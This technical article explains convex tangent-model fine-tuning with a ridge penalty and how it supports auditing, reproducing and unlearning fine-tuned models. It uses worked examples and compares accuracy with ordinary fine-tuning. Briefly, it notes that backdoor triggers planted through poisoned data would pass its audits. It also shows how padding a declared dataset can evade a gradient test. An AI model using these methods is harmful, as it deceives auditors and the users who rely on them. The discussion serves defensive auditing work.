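# Convex fine-tuning objectives as a basis for predictable and auditable adaptation

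## Fine-tuning, linearization and three audit tasks

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network already trained on a large, general dataset. The developer starts from the pretrained weights (the numbers that determine the network's output) and adjusts them using examples of a narrower task to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Convex fine-tuning replaces the network during fine-tuning with an approximation whose training problem is much simpler and can have exactly one best solution. The hope is that this makes changes to the model easier to predict, check and reverse.

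In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, in a typical way. They added an output layer of 2,048 random weights and trained the whole model for three passes over the data, in batches of 16 examples. Each batch changes the weights slightly, and each change depends on the weights left by the one before. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and early changes can determine which one a run ends in. The result depends on the order of the examples, the random values in the new layer and when training stops, even though these are unrelated to the task. A number called the seed fixes the random choices.

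The random seed can have a large effect on the fine-tuned model. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times, changing only the seeds. On a task that asks whether one sentence implies another, with 2,500 training examples, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and some runs did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Data order and the new layer's starting values contributed about equally to the spread, although the new layer held only 0.0006% of the weights. The seed also affects individual answers in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, with five seeds per task and measured how often two runs gave the same answer to the same question. On a large sentiment dataset, they agreed 98% of the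 time. On COPA, a small test of causal reasoning with two options per question, they agreed 68% of the time, with an average accuracy of 73%. Two models of that accuracy with unrelated errors would agree on about 61% of questions, so a good share of the individual answers depended on the seed.

### The tangent model

Hold the pretrained weights fixed as a *tangent point*. Write f(x) for the pretrained network's output on an input x, and u for the *weight change*, the vector that training adds to those weights. For small u, the output of the changed network is close to its first-order Taylor expansion:

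f(x) + ∇f(x) · u

Here ∇f(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at the tangent point. These derivatives are the *gradient features* of x. The *tangent model* is the expression itself. Training adjusts only u, and the developer keeps using the same expression afterwards, however large u has become.

The tangent model is linear in u. It is not linear in x. Take a toy network with two weights, f(x) = a·tanh(bx). Its gradient features are tanh(bx) and ax(1 − tanh²(bx)), so the tangent model is

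a·tanh(bx) + u₁·tanh(bx) + u₂·ax(1 − tanh²(bx)).

Doubling both u₁ and u₂ exactly doubles the correction to the pretrained output, but doubling x has a less simple effect because the model keeps the nonlinear dependence on x that pretraining produced.

The idea of adapting real networks this way comes from *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, in which Mu, Liang and Li (2020) trained linear classifiers on the gradient features of the upper layers of image networks. In *LQF* (linear quadratic fine-tuning), Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020) then linearized a whole image network and came close to the performance of ordinary fine-tuning on most of the everyday image tasks they tried.

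The model uses only the product ∇f(x)·u, so there is no need to compute every derivative for every example, which would be impractical at this scale. This *Jacobian-vector product* is the rate at which the output changes as the weights move from the tangent point in the direction u. One modified forward pass computes it, with each layer passing on both its usual output and that output's rate of change. For a layer that computes Wx + b, with weight changes U and c, the outgoing rate is Ux + c plus W times the incoming rate. Mu and colleagues estimate that this takes about twice the linear operations of fine-tuning the same layers, plus memory for a second copy of their weights. Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023), in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, worked out the corresponding rules for attention layers, the main component of current language models.

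The inner product of two examples' gradient features is the *neural tangent kernel*, k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′). It measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output on x. The original theory concerned networks of infinite width, where the kernel stays constant during training. The kernel also stays constant in a tangent model, because the features never change.

### Convex objectives and the ridge penalty

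A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A *convex objective* is a training loss with this property. Every local minimum of a convex objective is also a global minimum, but there may be many of them. A *strongly convex* objective curves upward by at least a fixed positive amount in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum.

With a tangent model this is easy to arrange. Let yᵢ be the desired output for training example xᵢ, and minimize

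½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ) − ∇f(xᵢ)·u)² + (λ/2)‖u‖².

The sum is the squared loss, a quadratic bowl in u. There are usually far more weights than examples, so the bowl has flat directions along which different weight changes fit the data equally well. The last term is the *ridge penalty*, a cost proportional to the squared length of the weight change. It adds curvature λ in every direction, and any λ above zero therefore makes the whole objective strongly convex. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is also convex in u and works with the same penalty. Squared loss has the further convenience of an explicit solution. The fitted model's output on a new input x is

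f(x) + k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹(y − f(X)),

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their desired outputs, K for the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples, and k(x, X) for the kernel values between x and each of them. Data order and stopping time appear nowhere in it.

The same penalty does not have this effect on an ordinary network. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) penalized the distance from the pretrained weights while fine-tuning a small language model, and they note that the objective remains non-convex. Strong penalties brought the network closer to its linearized counterpart, the tangent model. On a sentiment task, the gap between the two sets of outputs was 1.7 at λ = 50 and 3.4 at λ = 0.1, but it was 2.8 with no penalty, so the gap did not shrink steadily as the penalty grew.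 Accuracy was 89.3% at the strongest setting, against 93.0% at the best one. A network that stays near its tangent model shares that model's properties only approximately, so an auditor who wants the guarantees needs the developer to train and deploy the tangent model itself.

### Which designs are convex

In order of flexibility, the options are:

- The last layer only. The developer freezes everything below the output layer and fits a linear classifier to the activations underneath it. The output is already linear in these weights, so nothing is approximated. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, rely on this design for deletion: if the frozen part saw only public data, requests to remove private data concern the linear layer alone.
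- A tangent model of some layers. Mu and colleagues linearized the top of the network, and Liu and colleagues either the last attention block or the last seven.
- A tangent model of the whole network, as in LQF.

If u is held at zero in the lower layers, a tangent model of the whole network becomes a tangent model of the upper layers, so each model in the list includes the ones before it as special cases.

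The output layer can reintroduce randomness. A new task usually needs a new output layer, and the gradient features of all the layers below depend on that layer's weights at the tangent point. If those weights are random, two developers with different seeds face two different convex problems, each with its own unique solution. Mu and colleagues first fit the output layer to the frozen activations, then linearize around the result. The first step is also convex, and with a ridge penalty it gives every developer the same tangent point.

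LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the standard way to fine-tune language models with limited resources, is not on the list because its loss is generally not convex in the parameters it trains. LoRA keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds a product BA of two much smaller matrices, which are trained together. Suppose both matrices are single numbers and the best product is 1, so that the loss is (ba − 1)². The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but their midpoint, (0, 0), has a loss of 1. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, point out that the loss stays non-convex in the two factors even after the network is linearized around its pretrained weights.

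Their main result is more encouraging. For a slightly perturbed loss, bad local minima disappear once the rank r (the shared inner dimension of B and A) satisfies r(r + 1)/2 > KN, for N examples and K outputs. This condition is demanding because, even with a single output, rank 8 covers at most 35 examples, and 1,000 examples require rank 45. Even when the condition holds, many pairs of factors give the same product, so the endpoint is not unique. A developer who wants both convexity and LoRA's small number of trainable parameters can linearize with respect to the factors as well. LoRA starts with B at zero, which makes the derivative with respect to A zero, so the tangent model trains only B and keeps A fixed at its random initial value. The developer then has to declare A as part of the tangent point.

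### Verifying, reproducing and undoing

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common commercial arrangement in which a client supplies data and a training specification, a provider with the hardware does the fine-tuning, and an auditor checks the work. Such an auditor, or a regulator, may face three tasks.

Verifying means checking whether the weights came from the declared data and procedure. The reviewer receives the weights, the declaration and some evidence about the run, and must accept or reject the declaration, knowing that the provider may be lying. In the formal version in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), the evidence is a transcript containing the ordered data, the settings and seeds, and a series of saved weights. The reviewer should accept a true transcript with high probability and reject a false one. Xia and colleagues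 stress that a delivered model with a plausible loss curve is far too little evidence, because a provider can skip updates or alter the learning rate and invent the records. To replay even one step, their auditor also needs the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes giving the reviewer a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that the declared program produced the model, without revealing the underlying data.

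All this evidence concerns the training path. A strongly convex objective lets the reviewer check the endpoint instead, by computing the gradient of the declared loss at the delivered weights and testing whether it is close to zero. However, a training example that the final model already fits perfectly contributes nothing to the gradient of the squared loss, so the minimum is the same with or without it. The test can therefore show that the weights are right for the declared data, but not that the provider used no other data. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, require that a prover be unable to find a second dataset on which honest training would yield the same weights.

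To reproduce a model, a second party receives the data, code and settings, trains again, and checks whether the result is the same. Nobody need suspect fraud. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting "consistent computational results" from the same data, steps, methods, code and conditions. Whether a reproduction succeeds therefore depends on what "consistent" means, which could be identical bits, weights within some tolerance, or merely the same predictions.

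Identical bits are hard to get for reasons unrelated to convexity. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits, and different chips add long sums in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, therefore distinguish determinism, the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, the same bits on different hardware. Choi and colleagues regarded hardware noise as irreducible in 2023. Donaghy and colleagues have since trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that an outsider can replay every training step bit for bit on ordinary hardware, with some loss of speed. Exact reproduction therefore does not require a convex objective. With a convex objective, two parties using different chips, data orders and even optimizers should approach the same weights, though not necessarily identical bits,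 if both train for long enough.

The undoing task tests whether a developer can remove chosen data from a model as if it had never been used. The reviewer receives the original model, the altered model and a list of the examples to remove, and must decide whether the altered model matches one retrained without them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this task. In the exact version, the altered model must have the same probability distribution as the retrained one. In the approximate version, the two distributions may differ by a stated tolerance. The definition uses distributions because ordinary retraining gives a different model for each seed, so the reviewer has to compare one altered model with many valid retrained models. With a strongly convex objective and a fixed tangent point, there is only one valid retrained model.

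Making a model refuse a question or answer it wrongly does not count as unlearning in this sense. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in different terms in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They call removing given examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behavior. In their example, a classifier has to forget two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognizes circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star. Perfectly undoing the listed examples can therefore leave the unwanted behavior intact.

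The same gap limits verification and reproduction. Triantafillou and colleagues define training as minimizing the loss on a finite dataset, and learning as doing well on the wider population from which the data came. Convexity is a property of the training problem. It makes it possible to predict where the weights end up and how they shift when an example is added or removed. How the model will behave on untried inputs is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on the pretrained network inside f(x) and ∇f(x). If a client's dataset contains poisoned examples that plant a hidden trigger, and a tangent model can fit them, its unique minimum will contain the trigger, a second party will reproduce it faithfully, and the gradient test will pass. Xia and colleagues likewise state that their audit cannot catch harmful data that the parties have openly committed to.

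## What convexity proves

Two weights and three training examples are enough to illustrate everything a convex objective guarantees. For training example i, gᵢ denotes the gradient features and rᵢ the target, defined here as the desired output minus the pretrained network's output.

| Example | gᵢ | rᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 2 |

A weight change of (1, 2) fits the first two examples perfectly but adds 3 to the output on the third, whose target is 2. No weight change fits all three, so the best one is a compromise. Training minimizes

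L(u) = ½ Σᵢ (rᵢ − gᵢ·u)² + (λ/2)‖u‖²

with λ = 1.

### Why there is only one minimum

Take any weight change u and move away from it by v. Multiplying out the squares gives the new loss exactly:

L(u + v) = L(u) + ∇L(u)·v + ½ Σᵢ (gᵢ·v)² + (λ/2)‖v‖²

If u is a minimum, the gradient ∇L(u) is zero, so the second term vanishes. The third term is never negative, and the fourth is positive unless v is zero. Every other point therefore has a higher loss, so u is the only minimum.

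It remains to show that a minimum exists. Setting the gradient to zero gives

Hu = Σᵢ rᵢgᵢ, where H = Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI.

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Along any nonzero vector v, the curvature is vᵀHv = Σᵢ (gᵢ·v)² + λ‖v‖². This is positive, so H has an inverse and the equation has exactly one solution, u*.

In the example, the equation becomes 3u₁ + u₂ = 3 and u₁ + 3u₂ = 4, so u* = (0.625, 1.125). At u*, the model still misses the three targets by 0.375, 0.875 and 0.25.

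The argument works only because the model is linear in u. For an ordinary network with the same penalty, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues proved a bound on how far its outputs can drift from those of the tangent model. That bound grows with training time, so it gives no fixed guarantee for a run trained to convergence.

### Two formulas, both too large to use

Stack the gradient features as the rows of a matrix G and the targets in a vector r. The solution is then

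u* = (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹Gᵀr.

This is the weight-space form, and the matrix to invert has one row for every weight. The kernel-space form has one row for every training example instead. To derive it, write eᵢ = rᵢ − gᵢ·u* for the error that remains on example i, and e for the vector of these errors. The gradient is zero at u*, which means that λu* = Gᵀe. Substituting u* = Gᵀe/λ into e = r − Gu* gives (K + λI)e = λr, where K = GGᵀ is the table of kernel values. Hence

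u* = Gᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹r.

The intermediate step shows that the weight change is a sum of the training examples' gradient features, each multiplied by that example's remaining error and divided by λ. In the example, 0.375·(1, 0) + 0.875·(0, 1) + 0.25·(1, 1) = (0.625, 1.125).

Neither formula is practical at scale. For a network with 25 million weights, the weight-space matrix has about 6 × 10¹⁴ entries, or 5 petabytes at eight bytes each. The kernel is smaller but grows with the square of the dataset's size. It has one row for each combination of example and output, so 10,000 examples with 10 outputs give 100,000 rows and 10¹⁰ entries, about 80 gigabytes, which a large server can hold. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, needs over 1.8 terabytes, according to *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022). In *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled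 Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) count at least 1.69 × 10¹² entries and 4.2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, even with only one entry for each pair of images.

Approximations can make the kernel smaller. The 2022 paper's approximation stores one number per pair of examples regardless of the number of outputs, which cuts memory by a factor of 100 for ten classes. Mahowald and colleagues replace the dataset with a much smaller synthetic one and also compress the gradients, for a total saving of up to about 100,000 times in their experiments. But an approximate kernel generally has a different optimum. A developer could declare the approximation to be the model, and it would then have its own unique solution. The developer couldn't present that solution as the exact solution of the original problem.

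### Reaching the minimum in steps

In practice, developers approach u* by gradient steps, which need only Jacobian-vector and vector-Jacobian products. The speed of convergence depends on the curvature. Because the loss is quadratic, its gradient at any u is H(u − u*), so a full-gradient step of size η multiplies the remaining displacement by I − ηH. In the example, the curvature is 4 along the direction (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1). With η = 1/3, each step reduces the distance to u* to a third of what it was. Starting from u = 0, ten steps bring u to within about 0.00002 of u*.

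The condition number here is only 2. Achille and colleagues measured 1,482 for an image network at the start of training. With the best fixed step size, plain gradient descent on a quadratic with that condition number needs about 1,700 steps for each additional decimal digit of accuracy. During ordinary training the network's condition number fell to 180, because the network moved into a region with more even curvature. A tangent model's curvature is fixed from the start, so its condition number can't fall. Achille and colleagues therefore add a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the steps to make them longer in flat directions. It approximates the inverse of H, and they need to compute it only once.

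Convexity alone doesn't guarantee fast convergence, as Cao and Zhang (2026) show in *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks*. They trained a small network to approximate a smooth function of two variables, linearized it at the trained weights, and minimized the resulting convex squared loss with four standard iterative methods. All four stalled, with errors well above a direct solver's even after as many as a million iterations. The direct solver took under a second on a reduced version of the problem with far fewer free directions, and its solution lowered the trained network's mean squared test error from about 10⁻⁶ to nearly 10⁻¹².

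This test is more demanding than most fine-tuning because Cao and Zhang used no ridge penalty, which would have kept the smallest curvature above a fixed minimum, and because few classification tasks need errors near 10⁻¹². Still, an auditor who expects two developers to reach nearly the same weights needs both training runs to converge in the flat directions too, where progress is slowest and the remaining error barely affects the training loss.

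Before convergence, data order matters just as it does for an ordinary network. Suppose a developer drops the penalty, starts at zero and takes one step of size 0.5 per example, each time adding half the current error times gᵢ.

| Order | After first step | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 1.25) |
| 3, 2, 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) |

More passes don't solve the problem if the step size stays the same. As the first order is repeated, the weights at the end of each pass approach (0.5, 1.5). With the second order, they approach (0.75, 1.75). Neither run reaches the minimum without the penalty, which is (0.667, 1.667). Each example pulls the weights towards its own target, and with a constant step size these pulls never shrink to zero. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, likewise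 warn that stochastic gradient descent may miss the unique minimum of a strongly convex loss without a suitable learning-rate schedule. Two remedies are to shrink the steps gradually or to compute each step from the whole dataset.

### How far a submitted model can be from the optimum

The gradient of the declared loss at a submitted weight change u also limits how far u is from u*, even though the reviewer doesn't know u*. The gradient equals H(u − u*), and H has curvature of at least λ in every direction, so it stretches any vector by at least a factor of λ. Therefore ‖∇L(u)‖ ≥ λ‖u − u*‖, or

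‖u − u*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(u)‖/λ.

Suppose a provider submits the weights (0.6, 1.1) for the three examples. The errors are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, and the gradient is (−0.1, −0.1), with length 0.141. With λ = 1, the submitted weights can be at most 0.141 from the optimum. This bound is four times the true distance of 0.035 because it is calculated with a curvature of 1, while the curvature in the direction of the error is 4.

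The same inequality also implies that, on any input x, the outputs of the submitted model and the optimal one differ by at most ‖∇f(x)‖ times the bound on the difference in their weights. For an input with gradient features (1, 1), this limit is 0.2, and the true difference is 0.05. A reviewer can therefore set a tolerance on outputs and calculate how small the objective's gradient must be to guarantee it. The inequality holds however the provider obtained the weights, even by guessing.

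The bound divides the gradient's length by λ, so it grows large as λ shrinks. Achille and colleagues used penalties of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁵, the bound is 100,000 times the gradient's length, so its usefulness for a real network has to be measured.

At λ = 0 there is no bound, and the minimum may not be unique. Suppose the dataset contains only example 3. Every weight change with u₁ + u₂ = 2 fits it perfectly and has zero gradient, including (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). On an input with gradient features (1, 0), these three changes add 2, 1 and 0 to the pretrained output. Gradient descent from zero would find (1, 1), the shortest solution, but from another starting point it could find a different one. Any positive λ makes the minimum unique, though gradient descent may take very long to reach it if λ is tiny.

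### Removing one example

The same algebra gives the effect of deleting a training example without retraining. Removing example i subtracts its term from the loss. The full gradient is zero at u*, so the gradient of the reduced loss there is gᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is again the error of the full model on that example. The Hessian becomes H − gᵢgᵢᵀ. On a quadratic loss, one Newton step, which subtracts the inverse Hessian times the gradient, lands exactly on the minimum:

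u₋ᵢ = u* − (H − gᵢgᵢᵀ)⁻¹gᵢeᵢ

Inverting a new matrix for every example would be wasteful. Define hᵢ = gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, a single number. Multiplying H − gᵢgᵢᵀ by H⁻¹gᵢ gives (1 − hᵢ)gᵢ, so the inverse of H − gᵢgᵢᵀ turns gᵢ into H⁻¹gᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). The formula becomes

u₋ᵢ = u* − H⁻¹gᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

Statisticians call hᵢ the leverage of the example. If the example's target rose by 1, the model's output on it would rise by hᵢ. When λ is positive, the leverage is always below 1, so the divisor is never zero.

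For example 3, H⁻¹g₃ is (0.25, 0.25), the leverage is 0.5 and the error is 0.25. The correction is (0.25, 0.25) × 0.25/0.5 = (0.125, 0.125), and applying it gives (0.5, 1). Retraining on examples 1 and 2 alone means solving 2u₁ = 1 and 2u₂ = 2, which gives the same answer.

Influence functions, the most common tool for estimating the effect of training data, leave out the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) because they treat the Hessian as unchanged. In the example, they would predict that each weight moves by 0.0625, half the true amount. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports the same kind of underestimate in logistic regression on real image, text and audio data, and restoring the factor largely corrected it. The gap is widest when weights outnumber examples and λ is small, because a single example can then supply most of the curvature in some direction. A stronger penalty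 narrows the gap by lowering every example's leverage.

The effects of removing single examples don't sum to the effect of removing them together, even though each is exact. Removing example 1 alone changes the weights by (−0.225, 0.075), and removing example 3 alone changes them by (−0.125, −0.125). The sum is (−0.35, −0.05), but removing both changes them by (−0.625, −0.125). Both examples raise the first weight, and each has more influence on it once the other is removed. The exact calculation for a group uses the Newton step with the whole group's terms subtracted from H.

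The removal formula in the main LQF paper omits the error eᵢ, although the text below it defines eᵢ, and adds the correction instead of subtracting it. The derivation in *Supplementary Material for LQF* restores eᵢ but keeps the plus sign. Another sign mistake, in the inverse of the reduced Hessian, in effect turns 1/(1 − hᵢ) into 1/(1 + hᵢ). This would make the correction for example 3 a third of its proper size. The last mistake hardly matters when every leverage is close to zero, but a deletion procedure should not assume this.

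Both versions of the formula above also assume that training has converged. If the developer has the weights (0.6, 1.1) instead of u* and inserts the current error on example 3, the result is (0.45, 0.95), which is further from the correct (0.5, 1) than the submitted weights were from the original optimum. Golatkar and colleagues use a safer form, computing the gradient on all the remaining data at the current weights, converged or not, and then taking the Newton step. From (0.6, 1.1), this gives (0.5, 1) in one step.

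Exactness is lost again at full scale because H for a whole network is too large to store, let alone invert. Golatkar and colleagues approximate the Newton step by minimizing another quadratic function with stochastic gradient descent. They then add random noise to the weights because the remaining difference could reveal something about the deleted data.

### What changes with cross-entropy

With cross-entropy, which penalizes low probability on the correct label, the ridge penalty still makes the optimum unique. Any loss that is convex in u, plus (λ/2)‖u‖², satisfies

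(∇L(u) − ∇L(v))·(u − v) ≥ λ‖u − v‖²

for every pair u and v. If both were minima, the left side would be zero, so u and v would have to coincide. Setting v = u* also gives the distance bound from before, so a reviewer can apply the gradient test to cross-entropy without changing it.

The removal formula is only approximate for cross-entropy. The curvature of cross-entropy depends on the model's confidence, so it changes as the weights move, and one Newton step no longer reaches the new minimum exactly. Consider a model with a single weight, λ = 1, and two identical examples with gradient feature 1, positive labels and a pretrained output of zero. The optimum is 0.675. Retraining without one of the examples gives 0.401, while one Newton step gives 0.399 and an influence function gives 0.442.

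Until recently, it was unclear how the error grows with the size of the problem. Earlier upper bounds on the error of a Newton step grow with the cube of one over the smallest curvature. If λ is the only curvature that a developer can count on, halving it makes such a bound eight times larger. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, require strong curvature only near the Newton step. For logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs, they find that the average error of the Newton step is on the order of kd/n², up to logarithmic factors, for n examples, d weights and k random removals. For a single removal, the error of the influence function is larger by a factor of about √d.

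These rates support the Newton step as the better approximation, but they assume that d and k are both much smaller than √n. A tangent model of a whole network violates this assumption, because it has millions of weights and perhaps a few thousand examples. The assumption is more realistic for a small linear output layer trained on a large dataset. Squared loss removes the approximation error entirely, which is a clear advantage for a developer who expects deletion requests.

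### What the declaration has to fix

The optimum is unique only for a given tangent point, dataset, loss and λ. Small differences in how the developer writes the loss are enough to move it:

| Version of the loss, same three examples | Optimum |
|---|---|
| As above, λ = 1 | (0.625, 1.125) |
| λ = 2 | (0.533, 0.867) |
| λ = 1, without the ½ in front of the squared errors | (0.667, 1.333) |
| λ = 1, squared errors averaged instead of summed | (0.458, 0.708) |

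These variants occur in practice. Achille and colleagues print the loss without the ½, and Golatkar and colleagues average over the dataset. Averaging also affects deletion, because after an example is removed, each remaining one counts for more relative to the penalty. In the last row of the table, retraining without example 3 gives (0.333, 0.667), whereas the removal formula, which keeps each example's weight relative to the penalty unchanged, gives (0.25, 0.5). Either result is acceptable, but the parties need to agree in advance which one counts as the retrained model.

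The tangent point includes more than the pretrained weights. Achille and colleagues replace the network's activation functions with a variant that has a nonzero slope for negative inputs, which changes the gradient features. They also freeze the batch normalization statistics (the averages used to rescale signals inside the network), because otherwise the model would not be linear. For most tasks, they try training on both random and fixed crops of the images. With random crops, the objective is an average over all possible crops, so a reviewer can only estimate its gradient unless the developer declares a fixed list of crops.

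Developers also need to record how they chose λ. Because each λ has a unique optimum, a developer can train at one value, change it and continue training to the new optimum. The LQF supplement proposes this as a way to try several values with little computation. On Caltech-256, an image dataset, this gave test errors similar to those from restarting training for each value. But if the developer picks the value that does best on a validation set, that set influences the final weights through λ, and a gradient test on the training data would not reveal this influence.

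### Different data with the same optimum

Adding a fourth example with g = (1, 0) and r = 0.625 leaves the optimum at (0.625, 1.125), because the model at u* already fits that example exactly. Anyone can therefore pad a dataset without moving the optimum by labeling any input with the trained model's own output. Adding a group of examples with nonzero errors also leaves the optimum unchanged if their contributions eᵢgᵢ sum to zero.

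For ridge regression, Liu and Zhu (2015) prove in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* that a single invented example can produce any nonzero weight vector u* as the unique optimum. They choose a nonzero number a, then set the example's features to g = au* and its target to r = (λ + ‖g‖²)/a. With a = 1, the example g = (0.625, 1.125) with r = 2.656 reproduces the optimum of the original three examples. Logistic loss may require more than one copy of an example. By their formula, six identical examples would produce this weight vector if the pretrained outputs are zero.

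Liu and Zhu allow the features to be any vector. In a tangent model, g has to be the gradient of the network's output on an actual input, and there may be no image or sentence with the gradient that the recipe requires. Padding with self-labeled examples avoids this obstacle when targets can be any number, but it is harder with class labels because the model would have to output the label's exact target value. Any real test has a tolerance, though, so a provider can add an example to the declared dataset or remove one without failing the test if its contribution to the gradient is small enough. A reviewer who needs to know which data the provider used therefore needs separate evidence, such as a commitment to the dataset made before training.

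The distinction matters even when the extra example does not change the weights. Suppose one provider trained on the original three examples and another on all four, and both got the weights (0.625, 1.125). If each is then asked to delete example 3, the first provider's weights should become (0.5, 1) and the second's (0.542, 1), because the fourth example affects the weights once the third is removed.

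## Accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning

A tangent model can only reweight the gradient features from pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning can also learn new features, because the features change as the weights move. The accuracy lost by using a convex objective should therefore depend on how much the new task differs from what the network learned in pretraining. Most published comparisons fit that expectation.

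### Image classification with LQF

Achille and colleagues tested LQF on ten image datasets, starting from ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training only the last layer raised test error by a median of 71%. A plain tangent model, built as Mu and colleagues had proposed, raised it by 47%, and LQF raised it by 12%.

LQF makes three changes to the plain tangent model, all of which keep the objective convex. The most important is replacing cross-entropy with squared loss. The correction in a tangent model is a sum over tens of millions of weights, and it can grow large enough to saturate cross-entropy. When that happened, only the last layer's features trained effectively. LQF also adds the preconditioner and replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. A standard ReLU has zero output and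 zero derivative for negative inputs, so a unit that is off at the tangent point blocks the gradient to its own weights. In a tangent model, that gradient remains blocked throughout training.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | LQF | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (everyday objects) | 14.1 | 14.5 | 15.7 |
| MIT-67 (indoor scenes) | 20.5 | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
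| Stanford Dogs | 13.8 | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 7.1 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Malaria cells | 3.2 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 19.6 | 24.0 | 29.2 |
| Aircrafts (aircraft models) | 14.5 | 34.5 | 54.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6 | 27.1 | 47.3 |

These are test errors in percent. In relative terms, LQF's error is at most 3% higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning on five of the datasets and at least 22% higher on the other five, so the median increase of 12% is not typical of any dataset. The worst cases are Aircrafts and Cars, which require fine distinctions that were of little use in ImageNet pretraining. Achille and colleagues count chest X-rays among the tasks where LQF is comparable, but with an error of 7.1% against 4.6%, LQF misreads about 1.5 times as many images.

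Changing the network before linearizing it can recover some of the lost accuracy. ResNet-50 averages its last features over the image. When Achille and colleagues used the covariance of those features instead, LQF's error fell from 24.0% to 17.1% on birds and from 27.1% to 16.3% on cars. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of pooling had errors of 17.0% and 9.1%, so LQF nearly matched it on birds but not on cars.

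With only a few training examples per class, LQF did better on average than ordinary fine-tuning, except on Aircrafts. Achille and colleagues attribute this to the linear model's stronger built-in bias, which makes it less able to memorize accidental patterns. Part of the advantage may instead come from LQF's squared loss. Their ordinary runs used cross-entropy, and in a separate test squared loss tended to improve ordinary fine-tuning too when examples were scarce.

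Removing the preconditioner noticeably raised the test error, even though it should affect only the speed of training, since the minimum is the same with or without it. On Cars, LQF had an error of 27.1% with its usual preconditioner and 24.0% with the Adam optimizer. The two searches covered partly different penalty strengths, which may explain some of this, but incomplete convergence is also a plausible cause. If so, some published error rates were measured before training reached the optimum. This matters for auditing because a developer who trains until a strict gradient test passes could get a somewhat higher or lower accuracy than the published one.

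### Tangent transformers and weak baselines

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. With the last seven attention blocks linearized, the tangent model averaged 84.5% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 85.5% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same blocks. With only the last block linearized, the tangent model averaged 84.3%, compared with 85.0% for ordinary fine-tuning of that block.

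The average one-point drop in accuracy combines very different results. On Aircrafts, the seven-block tangent model reached 60.5% and ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.7%. On the five datasets closest to ImageNet, the tangent model was ahead by 1.7 to 6.8 points.

That lead probably comes more from a weak baseline than from the strength of the tangent model. Training only the classification layer also beat seven-block fine-tuning on all five of those datasets, with 90.7% accuracy against 84.8% on Stanford Dogs. Ordinary fine-tuning can in principle match classifier-only training by barely changing the other weights, so a lower result suggests overfitting or poor settings. Liu and colleagues tried only two learning rates and used no data augmentation. The smaller rate worked better for ordinary fine-tuning on every dataset, so an even smaller one might have improved the results further.

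A fairer comparison uses whichever depth, one block or seven, works better for each method on each dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning then averages 87.3% accuracy and the tangent model 84.9%, so the gap widens from 1.0 to 2.4 points. On the five datasets near ImageNet, the tangent model's average lead shrinks to 0.6 points.

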